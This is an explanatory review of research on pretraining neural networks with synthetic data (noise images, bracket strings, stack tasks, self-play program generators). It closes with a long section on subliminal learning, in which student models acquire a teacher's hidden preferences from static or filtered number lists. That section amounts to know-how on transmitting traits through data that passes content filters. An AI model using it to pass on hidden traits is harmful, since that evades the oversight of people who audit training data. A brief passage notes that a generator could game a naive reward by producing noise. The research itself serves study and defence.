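Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, compared many ways of generating images. One of the simplest is the dead leaves model, which drops circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes onto a canvas until they cover it. Another starts with static and adjusts it to match measured statistics of photographs. In most photographs, for instance, the strength of variations in brightness falls roughly as one over their frequency, so coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. A third uses StyleGAN, a network designed to generate realistic pictures, with random weights and no training. They also used feature visualisations, which are images adjusted to excite particular units in a network, and existing collections of fractals.

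They first trained a small AlexNet on 105,000 images of each kind and tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Then they trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on 1.3 million images from some of the sources and tested it on all 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the probes classified correctly.

| Pretraining images | AlexNet, 100 categories | ResNet-50, 1,000 categories |
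|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 21 | 4.4 |
| Fractals | 33 | 23.9 |
| Dead leaves, mixed shapes | 39 | 20.0 |
| Feature visualisations from a network trained on dead leaves | 39 | 28.5 |
| Static adjusted to match spectrum, colour and texture statistics | 40 | 35.3 |
| Untrained StyleGAN with oriented patterns | 43 | 38.1 |
| Photographs of places | 55 | 55.6 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 60 | 67.5 |

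Combining four of the generated sources raised the ResNet-50 score to 40.1 percent. All of these networks did far better than untrained ones but much worse than networks trained on real photographs.

The untrained networks also did much better than guessing, which would score 1 percent with 100 classes and 0.1 percent with 1,000. Random filters respond differently to different images, and a probe can use those differences to tell the images apart. On ImageNet-100, a probe on the untrained AlexNet scored 21 percent, while a probe on the raw pixels scored 9 percent.

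AlexNet did better when the training images had more realistic statistics. Static that matched only the frequency spectrum of photographs brought it to 31 percent. Adding more natural colours raised this to 37, and adding texture statistics (the distribution of local contrasts at several scales) raised it to 40. Images from StyleGAN with its standard random weights gave 34 percent, which rose to 43 only after the researchers replaced its filters with ones that produce edges and oriented patterns. The images depict nothing, but the best generators contain information about photographs that people had measured over decades and written into the programs.

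Diversity also mattered, and it sometimes conflicted with realism. Baradad and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Across their sources, accuracy rose with recall (a correlation of 0.83) and fell with precision (−0.67). Scenes from a computer game, for example, can look realistic but cover only a small part of what photographs show, while a source of stranger images may cover more. Among sources with similar recall, precision had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.22), so realism was still useful when it didn't reduce variety. These correlations come from at most a few dozen hand-picked sources, which differ in many other ways.

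Accuracy also depended on how much variation each image contained, and it peaked at a moderate amount. If two crops look almost the same wherever they come from, the network has little to compare, but if crops from the same image look entirely different, it can't match them.

On tasks that involve judging position or distance, pretraining on photographs often had no advantage over pretraining on noise. In a test of identifying the horizontal position of a simple shape, the untrained AlexNet scored 29 percent and the one pretrained on ImageNet photographs scored 15 percent. Training on pairs of crops probably makes a network ignore position, so this kind of pretraining can remove useful information as well as add it.

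### Reading the score for pure static

In *Shaping Useful Noise* (November 2026), Choi, Torralba and colleagues extended the comparison to pure static and to images from modern generators. They used DINO to pretrain ViT-S, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In DINO, the network sees one crop of an image and learns to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for another crop. The last column of the table shows how many ImageNet photographs, in 1,000 categories, a linear probe then classified correctly.

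| Pretraining images | Energy distance from photographs | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.500 | 20.3 |
| Perlin noise (smooth, cloud-like patterns) | 0.427 | 21.5 |
| Fractals | 0.426 | 23.9 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.309 | 24.7 |
| BigGAN | 0.112 | 28.4 |
| Diffusion model, best setting | 0.088 | 29.2 |

After training only on static, the ViT-S reached 20.3 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 0.1 percent. An untrained ViT-S with the same probe would be a more relevant baseline than guessing, but the study doesn't report one. The untrained ResNet-50 of Baradad and colleagues scored 4.4 percent on the same 1,000 categories. If an untrained ViT-S scored about the same, training on static would account for some 16 points.

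That inference is weak, because untrained networks differ a great deal. On ImageNet-100, the untrained AlexNet scored 21 percent and the untrained ResNet-50 only 11. The pretraining recipes aren't comparable either. ViT-S scored lower with diffusion images, whose generator had learned from real pictures, than ResNet-50 did with images from an untrained StyleGAN. The Gaussian score is therefore compatible with the network having learned a lot from static or very little. Some effect wouldn't be surprising, since Yu and Guth found that training on random pixels can prepare a network to memorise faster, and two overlapping crops of static share pixels that a network could learn to match. The differences within the table are easier to interpret. Fractals scored 3.6 points higher than static, and the best diffusion images scored 8.9 points higher.

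To predict which images will be useful, Choi and colleagues use a model that has learned the probability density p of ImageNet photographs. The energy of an image x is

E(x) = −log p(x).

Simple scenes tend to have low energy and densely textured ones high energy. Each generated image gets a rank u, the share of photographs with lower energy. For photographs, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The energy distance is how far, on average, the generated images' ranks would have to move to be spread evenly too.

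If every generated image has higher energy than any photograph, all the ranks are 1, and spreading them evenly between 0 and 1 moves them by 1/2 on average, the largest possible distance. Gaussian noise has exactly this score. If every generated image had the energy of the median photograph, all the ranks would be 1/2 and the distance would be 1/4, even though each image would be typical on its own. A low distance requires plain and busy images in about the same proportions as in photographs.

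FID, the most common measure of similarity between sets of images, can miss such differences because it compares only the means and covariances of features from a trained network. Suppose images had a single feature. One source gives it the values −1 and 1 equally often, and another gives it 0 half the time and −√2 and √2 a quarter of the time each. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is 0. But if the density of real images is proportional to exp(−x⁴), the energy is x⁴ plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, images from the first source always have energy 1, while those from the second have energy 0 or 4.

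Across nine sources, the rank correlation between energy distance and accuracy was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. Energy distance also predicted accuracy for a held-out source slightly better than FID did, with an average error of 0.82 points against 0.91. But nine sources are few, and those at the top, unlike those at the bottom, had learned from real pictures. When Choi and colleagues left out the diffusion images, FID predicted better. They also tested 14 of the older kinds of noise with a small convolutional network, and their figures give a rank correlation of only about −0.26 for those, although energy distance did better within each family. It seems to capture something useful, but other factors must matter too.

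### Brackets before photographs

A network can also gain from data that aren't images. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, pretrained vision transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, using 64 types of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to fill them in. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so the network has to keep track of nested pairs over long stretches. They skipped the part of the network that reads image patches and fed in a fixed random vector for each bracket instead. Then they trained the network on photographs in the usual way.

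With a warm-up equal to 1 percent of the training budget, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. Alternatively, the network could match its original accuracy with 28 percent fewer presentations of photographs. Tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, show which parts of the warm-up mattered:

| Warm-up | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5 |
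| Nested brackets | 72.0 |
| Brackets that may cross, as in ([)] | 70.1 |
| A random string followed by its copy | 66.4 |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.2 |
| Nested brackets, with the trained weights then shuffled within each layer | 69.5 |

Shuffling the brackets, which kept every symbol but removed their order, turned a gain of 3.5 points into a loss of 1.3. Structure alone wasn't enough, though, since copying is perfectly regular and also hurt performance. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the trained weights, about 1 point of the gain remained. This remaining gain may come from the size of the weights, as some of the benefit of random labels did.

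Most of the useful change was in the late layers. Keeping only the last four of 12 layers from the warm-up gave 71.7 percent, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9. By contrast, the networks that Maennel and colleagues trained on random labels gained in their early layers and could lose in their later ones. Brackets contain no information about what neighbouring pixels look like, so a network trained on them must learn something else, presumably how to relate distant parts of a sequence.

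### Stacks and queues

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues later used a similar warm-up for language models with 135 and 360 million parameters (*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, 2026). Each training sequence described operations on a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The model had to give the final contents, such as A and C after "push A, push B, pop, push C". This phase added about 1 percent to the number of training tokens. The models then trained on ordinary web text and finally on questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the director of a particular film was born.

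On MuSiQue, a collection of such questions, the warm-up raised the smaller model's F1 score by 3.9 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. The gains were mainly on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, with no consistent improvement on questions that compare two separate facts. The warm-up did not improve the smaller model's prediction of ordinary text, and it made the larger model's slightly worse.

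A queue removes the oldest item instead of the newest, so after the same four operations it holds B and C. Models first trained on queues did worse on these questions than models trained only on web text, even though both predicted text about equally well. The stack and queue tasks use the same input sequences and differ only in which item is removed. One possible reason for the result, which the experiments don't establish, is that a queue is easier to solve by counting. After three removals, the first three items are gone, whereas in a stack the model has to work out which item each removal took. Models trained on a third version, in which they had to give the stack's contents in random order, kept much of the benefit.

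Stack training helped most before web text, helped less partway through, and gave no average improvement afterwards. The early advantage lasted through billions of tokens of text. In separate tests, Shinnick and colleagues either shuffled the trained weights or replaced them with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each matrix. They then trained the altered models on an artificial task that requires following up to four links in a chain. Both kinds of altered model learned the task somewhat better than a model with ordinary random weights, but much worse than one with the intact weights. The benefit therefore depended on how the weights were arranged as well as on their scale.

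### Shuffled tokens and molecules

The order of symbols also mattered in chemistry, but the evidence that disorder does harm is weaker there. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on abstract sequences, then on 250,000 molecules written in SMILES, a text notation, and finally on predicting a measured property. The best abstract task, reversing a sequence, reduced the error in predicting lipophilicity (how readily a substance dissolves in fats) by 4.8 percent. A task with crossing brackets reduced it by 3.5 percent.

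Pretraining on crossing-bracket sequences with shuffled tokens led to a later error of 0.418, about 2.5 percent higher than the 0.408 without any abstract pretraining. This difference is smaller than the baseline's variation between runs, which was about 0.013. The full procedure included only this one shuffled task. A shorter procedure, which skipped the training on molecules, included shuffled versions of all five abstract tasks, and none did better than random starting weights. Shuffling clearly removed the benefit of abstract pretraining, but training on the shuffled sequences may not have done real damage.

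Too much training on structured data could do more harm than shuffling. In the shorter procedure, training on one version of the nested-bracket task reduced the error by 9.6 percent after 6,000 steps but increased it by 13.3 percent after 24,000, when the network had learned the brackets almost perfectly. Friedemann and colleagues suggest that a network learns broadly useful structure first and then specialises. For the bracket and reversal tasks, most of the useful structure was in the attention layers, and discarding the other weights delayed or prevented the harm from longer training.

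The benefits also depended on what the network had to predict. On the smallest dataset, which had 642 molecules, four of the five abstract tasks raised the average error, though differences there were hard to distinguish from chance.

### Better prediction without better language skills

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models first on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music and grammars helped most. Models that started with either needed about 60 percent as many tokens to reach the baseline's final loss, including the tokens from the first stage. However, a lower prediction error on text does not necessarily mean better knowledge of language.

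But none of the abstract data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. The estimated effects were around one percentage point or less, with uncertainty ranges that included zero. Additional English text from Wikipedia reduced the loss by far more than any of the abstract data did, and it raised the test scores by 1.2 to 1.3 points.

The control used sequences of independent random numbers, and even these lowered the later loss slightly, although they have no structure. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that a very simple adjustment of the starting weights may improve training. The models could also learn about the format, for example that all the numbers in use are equally likely. On language tests that needed no further training, the random numbers appeared to lower scores slightly, by an estimated 0.6 points, with a range from a 1.2-point drop to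 a 0.1-point gain. The loss on later text and the usefulness of a network therefore don't always improve together, as was also the case for stacks and queues.

Since the best data depend on the later task, a program can search for them. In *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates abstract sequences. Each version is scored by how well a tiny transformer learns a real dataset after training on the program's output. These transformers have 690,000 parameters, far fewer than the other language models here. Pretraining them on a published set of hand-made tasks led to higher error than no pretraining on three of four datasets, though the difference was negligible on one of the three. Data from the searched programs beat every other kind of abstract data on all four datasets, but only matched no pretraining on one.

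Much of the search's benefit is faster learning. Its lead over other abstract data shrank as training on the real data continued, from 0.78–1.55 units of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) after 2,000 steps to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000. The search also uses real data to compute its scores, and it gives the language model short samples of that data before each rewrite. The design of the final programs therefore contains information about the text or code they are meant to help with, even though the programs produce only abstract symbols.

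### A learner that generates its own data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and trained models without any natural data, leaving a second model to find useful sequences. Both are transformers with random initial weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation. The learner predicts the output of these programs, one byte at a time (a byte is a number from 0 to 255). Each round has four steps:

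1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds altered versions of earlier successful programs, and some old ones so that the generator doesn't forget them.
2. A computer runs every program, with random input available if the program asks for it, and records the bytes that come out.
3. The learner takes one training step on these bytes.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the highly rewarded ones.

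The difficult part is designing the reward. The team first considered rewarding the generator for programs whose output was hard to predict, but adding random bytes to a sequence makes it harder to predict without giving the learner anything to learn. The generator could therefore have earned high rewards by producing noise.

They chose a reward that compares two directions. The first is the gradient ∇L of the learner's loss on a program's output, which gives the change in weights that this output calls for. The second is the change in the learner's weights since the halfway point of training so far, θ_past − θ. The reward is the size of their overlap:

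r = |⟨∇L, P(θ_past − θ)⟩|,

where P rescales each weight in the way the training method does. Ignore P, and suppose that a learner has two weights, of which only the first has changed recently, by 2. A program with gradient (0.5, 0.1) earns 2 × 0.5 = 1. One with gradient (0.1, 3) earns only 0.2, although it calls for a much larger change. A program that the learner already predicts well has almost no gradient and earns almost nothing. Random bytes do produce gradients, but these have no reason to line up with what the learner has been learning. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale, so the explanation of why it works is partly after the fact.

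By round 512, the generator had produced programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for cubic sequences. Random sampling from a fixed distribution that favours short programs would not be expected to produce either within 53,000 rounds. New learners trained on the output of later generators also extracted more structure, as measured by epiplexity, than those trained on the output of earlier ones.

To test for transfer, the team measured how well the learner predicted natural data it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies and DNA. The loss fell steadily as self-play used more computation. It fell much more slowly with programs sampled from the fixed distribution, although they covered the same space. Data from artificial grammars did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

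The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It learned to reverse strings, look up paired items and simulate a stack almost perfectly. Given pairs of numbers and their sums, it first copied earlier bytes, then its predictions became less certain, and after about eight examples it added correctly.

The self-play model then learned faster from real data than a model that started with random weights. It needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million to converge on a set of environmental sounds, and 421 million instead of 588 million on small photographs. These figures don't include the self-play training. The difference in final loss was much smaller. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't known whether the results hold at the scale of commercial systems. Natural data also had a small influence, because the researchers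 used the loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

### Universal regularities and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a predictor needs into universal structure, which recurs in many kinds of data, and contingent information, which is specific to one world or source. Repetition and nesting are universal, whereas the spelling of a word or the capital of a country is contingent.

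DNA shows how much the first kind can achieve. In the study's test data, each position held one of eight symbols (four bases, in upper and lower case), but the learner had to choose among all 256 bytes. Giving every byte equal probability takes 8 bits per symbol. A learner that detects that only eight symbols appear can reduce this to 3 bits without prior knowledge of biology. It gets the list of symbols from the sequence it is reading, and it has learned from training to expect that symbols seen so far will appear again.

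The proposed formula for the loss has a term for each resource:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ,

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information available, D_u the amount of universal structure, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The other letters are constants. Self-play increases D_u and leaves D_c unchanged, so the third term becomes a fixed cost that no further self-play can reduce. The formula can't hold literally when D_c is zero, since the term would be infinite, while even a uniform guess costs only 8 bits per byte.

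On several kinds of data, the loss approached its floor about as fast as it does for models trained on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously take this as evidence that much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining comes from universal structure. But a similar rate of improvement doesn't mean a similar loss, because the floor is higher without contingent information. They also didn't measure the two kinds of information separately, so the formula is an interpretation that fits the curves but still needs its own test.

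The limit on contingent facts doesn't depend on the formula. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether the capital of France is Paris or Lyon. Self-play would run in exactly the same way in both, because no step of it depends on France. If W is the fact in question and θ the learner's final weights, then P(W | θ) = P(W), and the weights are no help in finding out which world one is in. More computation would make the learner better at predicting sequences and leave this equation as it is. (Choosing the settings on real text breaks the independence slightly, but a handful of learning rates can hold very few facts.)

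A learner of this kind can still use information it is given. If a passage states that the capital of France is Lyon, a model that has learned to expect repetition will predict "Lyon" the next time the passage mentions the capital, whether or not that is true. Nothing it learned in self-play helps it judge whether the passage is correct. To do that, it would need other evidence about France and a way to weigh that evidence against the passage.

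Mathematics is an exception, because arithmetic is the same in programs as in the real world. When a program adds two numbers, its output is a correct sum (except that bytes wrap around to 0 after 255), so a learner trained on enough such programs can learn addition that holds everywhere. Self-play can therefore teach a learner what programs do, but not which programs describe the world.

Even universal structure helps a learner only on some kinds of data. The no-free-lunch argument implies that expecting repetition, for example, gains nothing on average over all possible sequences. It helps with text, photographs and DNA because these happen to contain repetition. Cowsik and colleagues had to test the learner on real data to find this out, since self-play alone could not have revealed it.

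## Noise inputs paired with another network's outputs

A learner can acquire facts such as the capital of France from noise if a trained network supplies the targets, because that network's outputs depend on its weights, which depend on its training data. Self-play cannot teach such facts, because nothing in its training data depends on them. In one experiment, a student network trained on static learned to classify handwritten digits, but only if it started with the same random weights as its teacher. In another, a student acquired its teacher's preference for cats from lists of numbers. Both are examples of subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025 and described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

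### Learning digits from static

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. This layer feeds two separate sets of outputs, ten that stand for the digits and 20 extra ones that stand for nothing. The experiment has three steps:

1. The teacher and the student start with the same random weights. The teacher trains on MNIST, using only its digit outputs, and reaches 96.4 percent accuracy on test images. Its extra outputs have no target, but they change anyway because they depend on the hidden layer.
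2. The researchers feed the teacher images of Gaussian noise and record its extra outputs. The student trains to reproduce these 20 numbers for each image. It gets no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.
3. The researchers test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

| Student | Accuracy on digits (percent) |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Same initial weights, both output layers frozen | 73.11 |
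| Different initial weights | 9.52 |
| Same initial weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37 |
| No training | 8.37 |

Guessing would get about 10 percent. With the hidden layer frozen, the student scores exactly the same as with no training, because the weights of the extra outputs have no effect on the digit outputs. All of the transfer therefore happens through changes to the hidden layer.

The student's digit layer keeps its random initial weights throughout training. The student can still classify digits because the teacher's hidden layer was trained together with a digit layer that started from the same weights. If the student's hidden layer acquires part of the change in the teacher's hidden layer, the student's digit layer can convert its output into digit predictions.

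### The one-step argument

The mathematics is simplest when the teacher's weights have changed only slightly. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and Δ the change in the teacher's weights during its training. For a given noise image, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights.

1. The two networks were identical before the teacher trained, so their extra outputs now differ by about JΔ.
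2. The student reduces half the squared difference by gradient descent. With step size η, its weights change by ηJᵀ(JΔ) = ηJᵀJΔ.
3. The matrix JᵀJ is positive semi-definite, which means that vᵀJᵀJv is never negative for any v. This holds because vᵀJᵀJv equals ‖Jv‖², a squared length.
4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖², which is zero or positive.

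The student's step is the teacher's change Δ multiplied by a positive semi-definite matrix, so it can't point away from that change. If the teacher took a single gradient step of size η_T on its digit loss L, then Δ = −η_T∇L. To first order, the student's step changes that loss by −(η/η_T)‖JΔ‖², so training on noise either lowers the student's digit loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the network has two weights and a single extra output, and the teacher's weights have changed by (3, −1). For one noise image, J = (1, 2). The teacher's output has risen by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the student's weights move along (1, 2), which is 82 degrees from the teacher's change. For another image, J = (1, −1) and the output has risen by 4, which adds a step along (4, −4). Together, the two steps move the student along (5, −2), only about 3 degrees from the teacher's change. Varied images can therefore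 transmit most of the change together, although each transmits only a small part.

The argument fails if the two networks have different initial weights. Their extra outputs then differ mainly because those random weights are unrelated, and reducing that difference has nothing to do with digits.

Li and colleagues carry out a similar calculation for the digit outputs themselves. For a single training image, the student's digit outputs change by

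ηη_T MMᵀ(−∇ℓ),

where −∇ℓ is the direction that improves the answer for that image, and M describes how the digit outputs and the extra outputs are connected through the hidden layer. MMᵀ is also positive semi-definite. It has at most as many independent directions as there are extra outputs, so a network with very few of them should transfer less. In the experiments, accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs went from one to ten, then levelled off, with a maximum of about 83 percent. The forum user zroe1, in *zroe1's Shortform*, found a similar limit in a student's weights, where about as many directions stood out from the untrained weights as there were extra outputs.

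### Why noise worked better than digits

Students trained on Gaussian or uniform noise classified digits better than students trained on real digits with the same kind of target. Students trained on digits with shuffled pixels or on a constant grey image did even worse or failed, so depicting nothing isn't enough to make an image useful for training.

Li and colleagues describe noise as a broadband probe. When a hidden unit in this network is active, the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to the input image, so an image can transmit only the part of the teacher's change that lies along it. Real digits have many pixels in common and vary strongly in only a few directions, so a student trained on them learns much the same part of the change from each image. Noise images vary about equally in every direction. Averaged over many of them, JᵀJ scales different parts of the teacher's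 change more evenly, much as the second image does in the example with two weights.

Li and colleagues also suggest that structured images fail because their gradients hardly overlap with those of the test digits. This explanation is hard to apply to real digits, which usually overlap with other digits more than noise does. The evenness of noise seems to explain this comparison better.

### Over many steps

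The one-step argument guarantees less for real training, which takes many steps. The teacher's total change is no longer a single gradient step, J changes along with the weights, and what the teacher learned from one digit can interfere with another. As long as the linear approximation holds, the student still moves towards the teacher's weights, but its digit loss may not fall at every step. Li and colleagues split the student's update into a positive semi-definite part and disturbances from drift and interference. They argue that the disturbances average out while the helpful part accumulates. Their measurements over 1,500 steps fit this, but they don't prove that it must happen.

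Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the idea more directly in a network with two hidden layers and three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, students averaged 55.3 percent accuracy on digits, ranging from 26 to 76 percent. At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78 percent of steps, but its average was only 0.0075, equivalent to an angle of about 89.6 degrees. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative.

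Kitkana and Arora then removed the shared component from the student's gradient whenever the two gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. At the average angle, the removed component is less than 0.01 percent of the gradient's squared length, so a tiny but persistent bias produced nearly all of the transfer. The test may somewhat exaggerate the bias's effect, because it left the component in place on steps where that component made digit classification worse.

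### A favourite animal in lists of numbers

Experiments with language models use lists of numbers instead of static. Researchers give a teacher model a preference, for example by prompting it to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and asked each model for its favourite animal 2,000 times. The original model named cats in 3.1 percent of answers, a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher in 2.9 percent, and a student of the teacher prompted to love cats in 91.1 percent.

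The kind of text also mattered. Number lists led to 90.8 percent in this comparison, compared with 63.1 percent for short replies to random words and 34.3 percent for answers to medical questions. For the replies and medical answers, the filter removed only texts that mentioned cats, so subtler hints could have remained, yet both kinds of text transferred the preference less than the numbers did. This fits the idea that varied inputs transmit more, although it is a single test of one preference in one model.

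In the digit experiment, the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs. Here it trains only on the numbers the teacher sampled, not their probabilities. Training on sampled tokens pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as training on the probabilities, but with much more noise. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a small share of tokens, at positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

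Researchers have proposed several explanations for how such differences turn into a preference for an animal:

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | The preference shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and the student learns the same shift | A preference transfers only if a single shift can produce it |
| Adapter artefacts | Training only a small adapter leads to an unusual solution | Transfer disappears when all the weights can change |
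| Number frequencies | The preference changes how often the teacher writes each number | Transfer survives when the order of the numbers is lost |
| Non-semantic structure | The weights contain accidental links between animals and numbers | The same random noise in both models strengthens transfer |

These explanations can each be partly true. For example, accidental links could change the number frequencies, and a student could learn a steering vector in response.

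### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculated one for each teacher from the average change its animal prompt made to its activations. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted each student's activations, and found that this shift aligned more closely with the teacher's vector as training went on. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift in the finished student removed more than half the effect, so other changes probably contributed too.

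Blank and colleagues found that a preference transferred more strongly if its steering vector had a strong effect on the original model. For four of the 16 animals they tried with Qwen, the vector had no effect and the preference did not transfer. Students trained on data from teachers with random steering vectors learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait.

Two later studies give reason to doubt how general this explanation is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared teachers given a steering vector with teachers given a prompt. Students of steered teachers learned a matching shift, strongest at the layer where the researchers had applied the vector. Students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Training only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers also did not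 produce reliable transfer. Blank and colleagues ran their main experiments on other models and calculated their vectors from different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned 102 teachers from the same small model, Pythia-160M, to prefer dogs, and compared them. Teachers whose vectors had a larger effect also transferred more. But once the researchers controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs, its vector explained almost none of the remaining differences in transfer. Vectors may therefore predict transfer mainly because they reflect the strength of the preference.

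### Adapters and context

Most of these experiments train a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. An adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer in Qwen was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

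The effect also depended on the surrounding text. A student with a rank-32 adapter named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, which introduced the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the student named wolves in 12.9 percent of answers, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

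Other experiments show that transfer doesn't require an adapter. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) tuned the learning rate and used enough data to obtain transfer at all ranks and when training all the weights. Tang and colleagues also observed it when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, but only with plain stochastic gradient descent. They saw no transfer with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, at any of the eight learning rates they tried. Blank and colleagues had found instead that transfer needed an adaptive optimizer like AdamW. Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, because with adapters, the best rate for plain gradient descent was several hundred times the best rate for AdamW.

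Low-rank training therefore seems to make transfer easier without being its cause, since transfer also occurs in the digit networks, which have no adapters. Separately, the dependence on context suggests that a single test prompt can greatly understate or overstate what a student has acquired.

### Number frequencies

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of a teacher's numbers were enough. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's sequences. Then they replaced every number in sequences from the original model with an independent draw from those counts. The new sequences kept the teacher's frequencies but lost the order of its numbers and any relation to the prompt.

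The share of transfer that survived is

(p_frequencies − p_control) / (p_teacher − p_control),

where each p is the probability that a student gives to the animal's name after training on the artificial sequences, the original model's sequences or the teacher's own. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the probabilities were 0.459, 0.011 and 0.730, so 62 percent survived. Across four animals and three Pythia models of this size, the share ranged from 40 to 92 percent. For elephants in four OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters, it ranged from 5 to 36 percent.

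Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. Tang and colleagues reassigned the same probabilities to other numbers with the same number of digits, which kept the overall shape of the distribution. Transfer then fell almost to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons.

However, the high Pythia figures partly reflect the teachers' short answers. These teachers generated an average of 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per sequence, so their data contained little order that could be lost, while the artificial sequences had about ten numbers. With artificial sequences of one number, only 29 percent of the dog transfer remained in the final Pythia-160M model. Among 12 teachers that generated longer sequences, an average of 11 percent remained even with full-length artificial sequences. Length doesn't explain the lower OLMo figures, because the strong OLMo teachers also usually generated one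 number.

The order of the numbers seems to matter more in larger models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling preserves how often each number appears, but transfer to the student dropped sharply.

Number frequencies can therefore carry much of the signal in some models and little in others. They also don't fully explain the effect, because something inside the student must connect writing a particular number more often with naming a particular animal.

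### Accidental links in the weights

The connection could be meaningful. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. The connection could also be an accident of random initial weights or of packing many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. Hadley and Gultepe call accidental connections non-semantic.

To test whether transfer depended on meaningful associations or accidental links, researchers added Gaussian noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken transfer if it obscured meaningful associations that transfer relied on, but strengthen transfer if it created more of the accidental links that transfer relied on. With the noise, the gain in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. The noise barely changed the models'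 preferences before fine-tuning.

This supports the idea of accidental links, but it doesn't prove that they cause transfer in unaltered models. Noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help separate these possibilities, since the two models would then share fewer accidental links, but Hadley and Gultepe did not run that test.

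Accidental links would explain why similar preferences don't necessarily lead to similar numbers. They would also explain why teacher and student should start as the same model, because the student needs the links that shaped the teacher's numbers. In a 2025 summary of work by Cloud and colleagues, Anthropic reported that transfer failed when teacher and student had different base models.

### Transfer without shared initial weights

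Tang and colleagues tested whether transfer was weaker between models that differed in their initial weights, their pretraining text or the order of that text. They first had to train replacements for some public Pythia models. The public models were supposed to start from different weights, but by the first training step their saved weights were the same as those of the original Pythia-160M.

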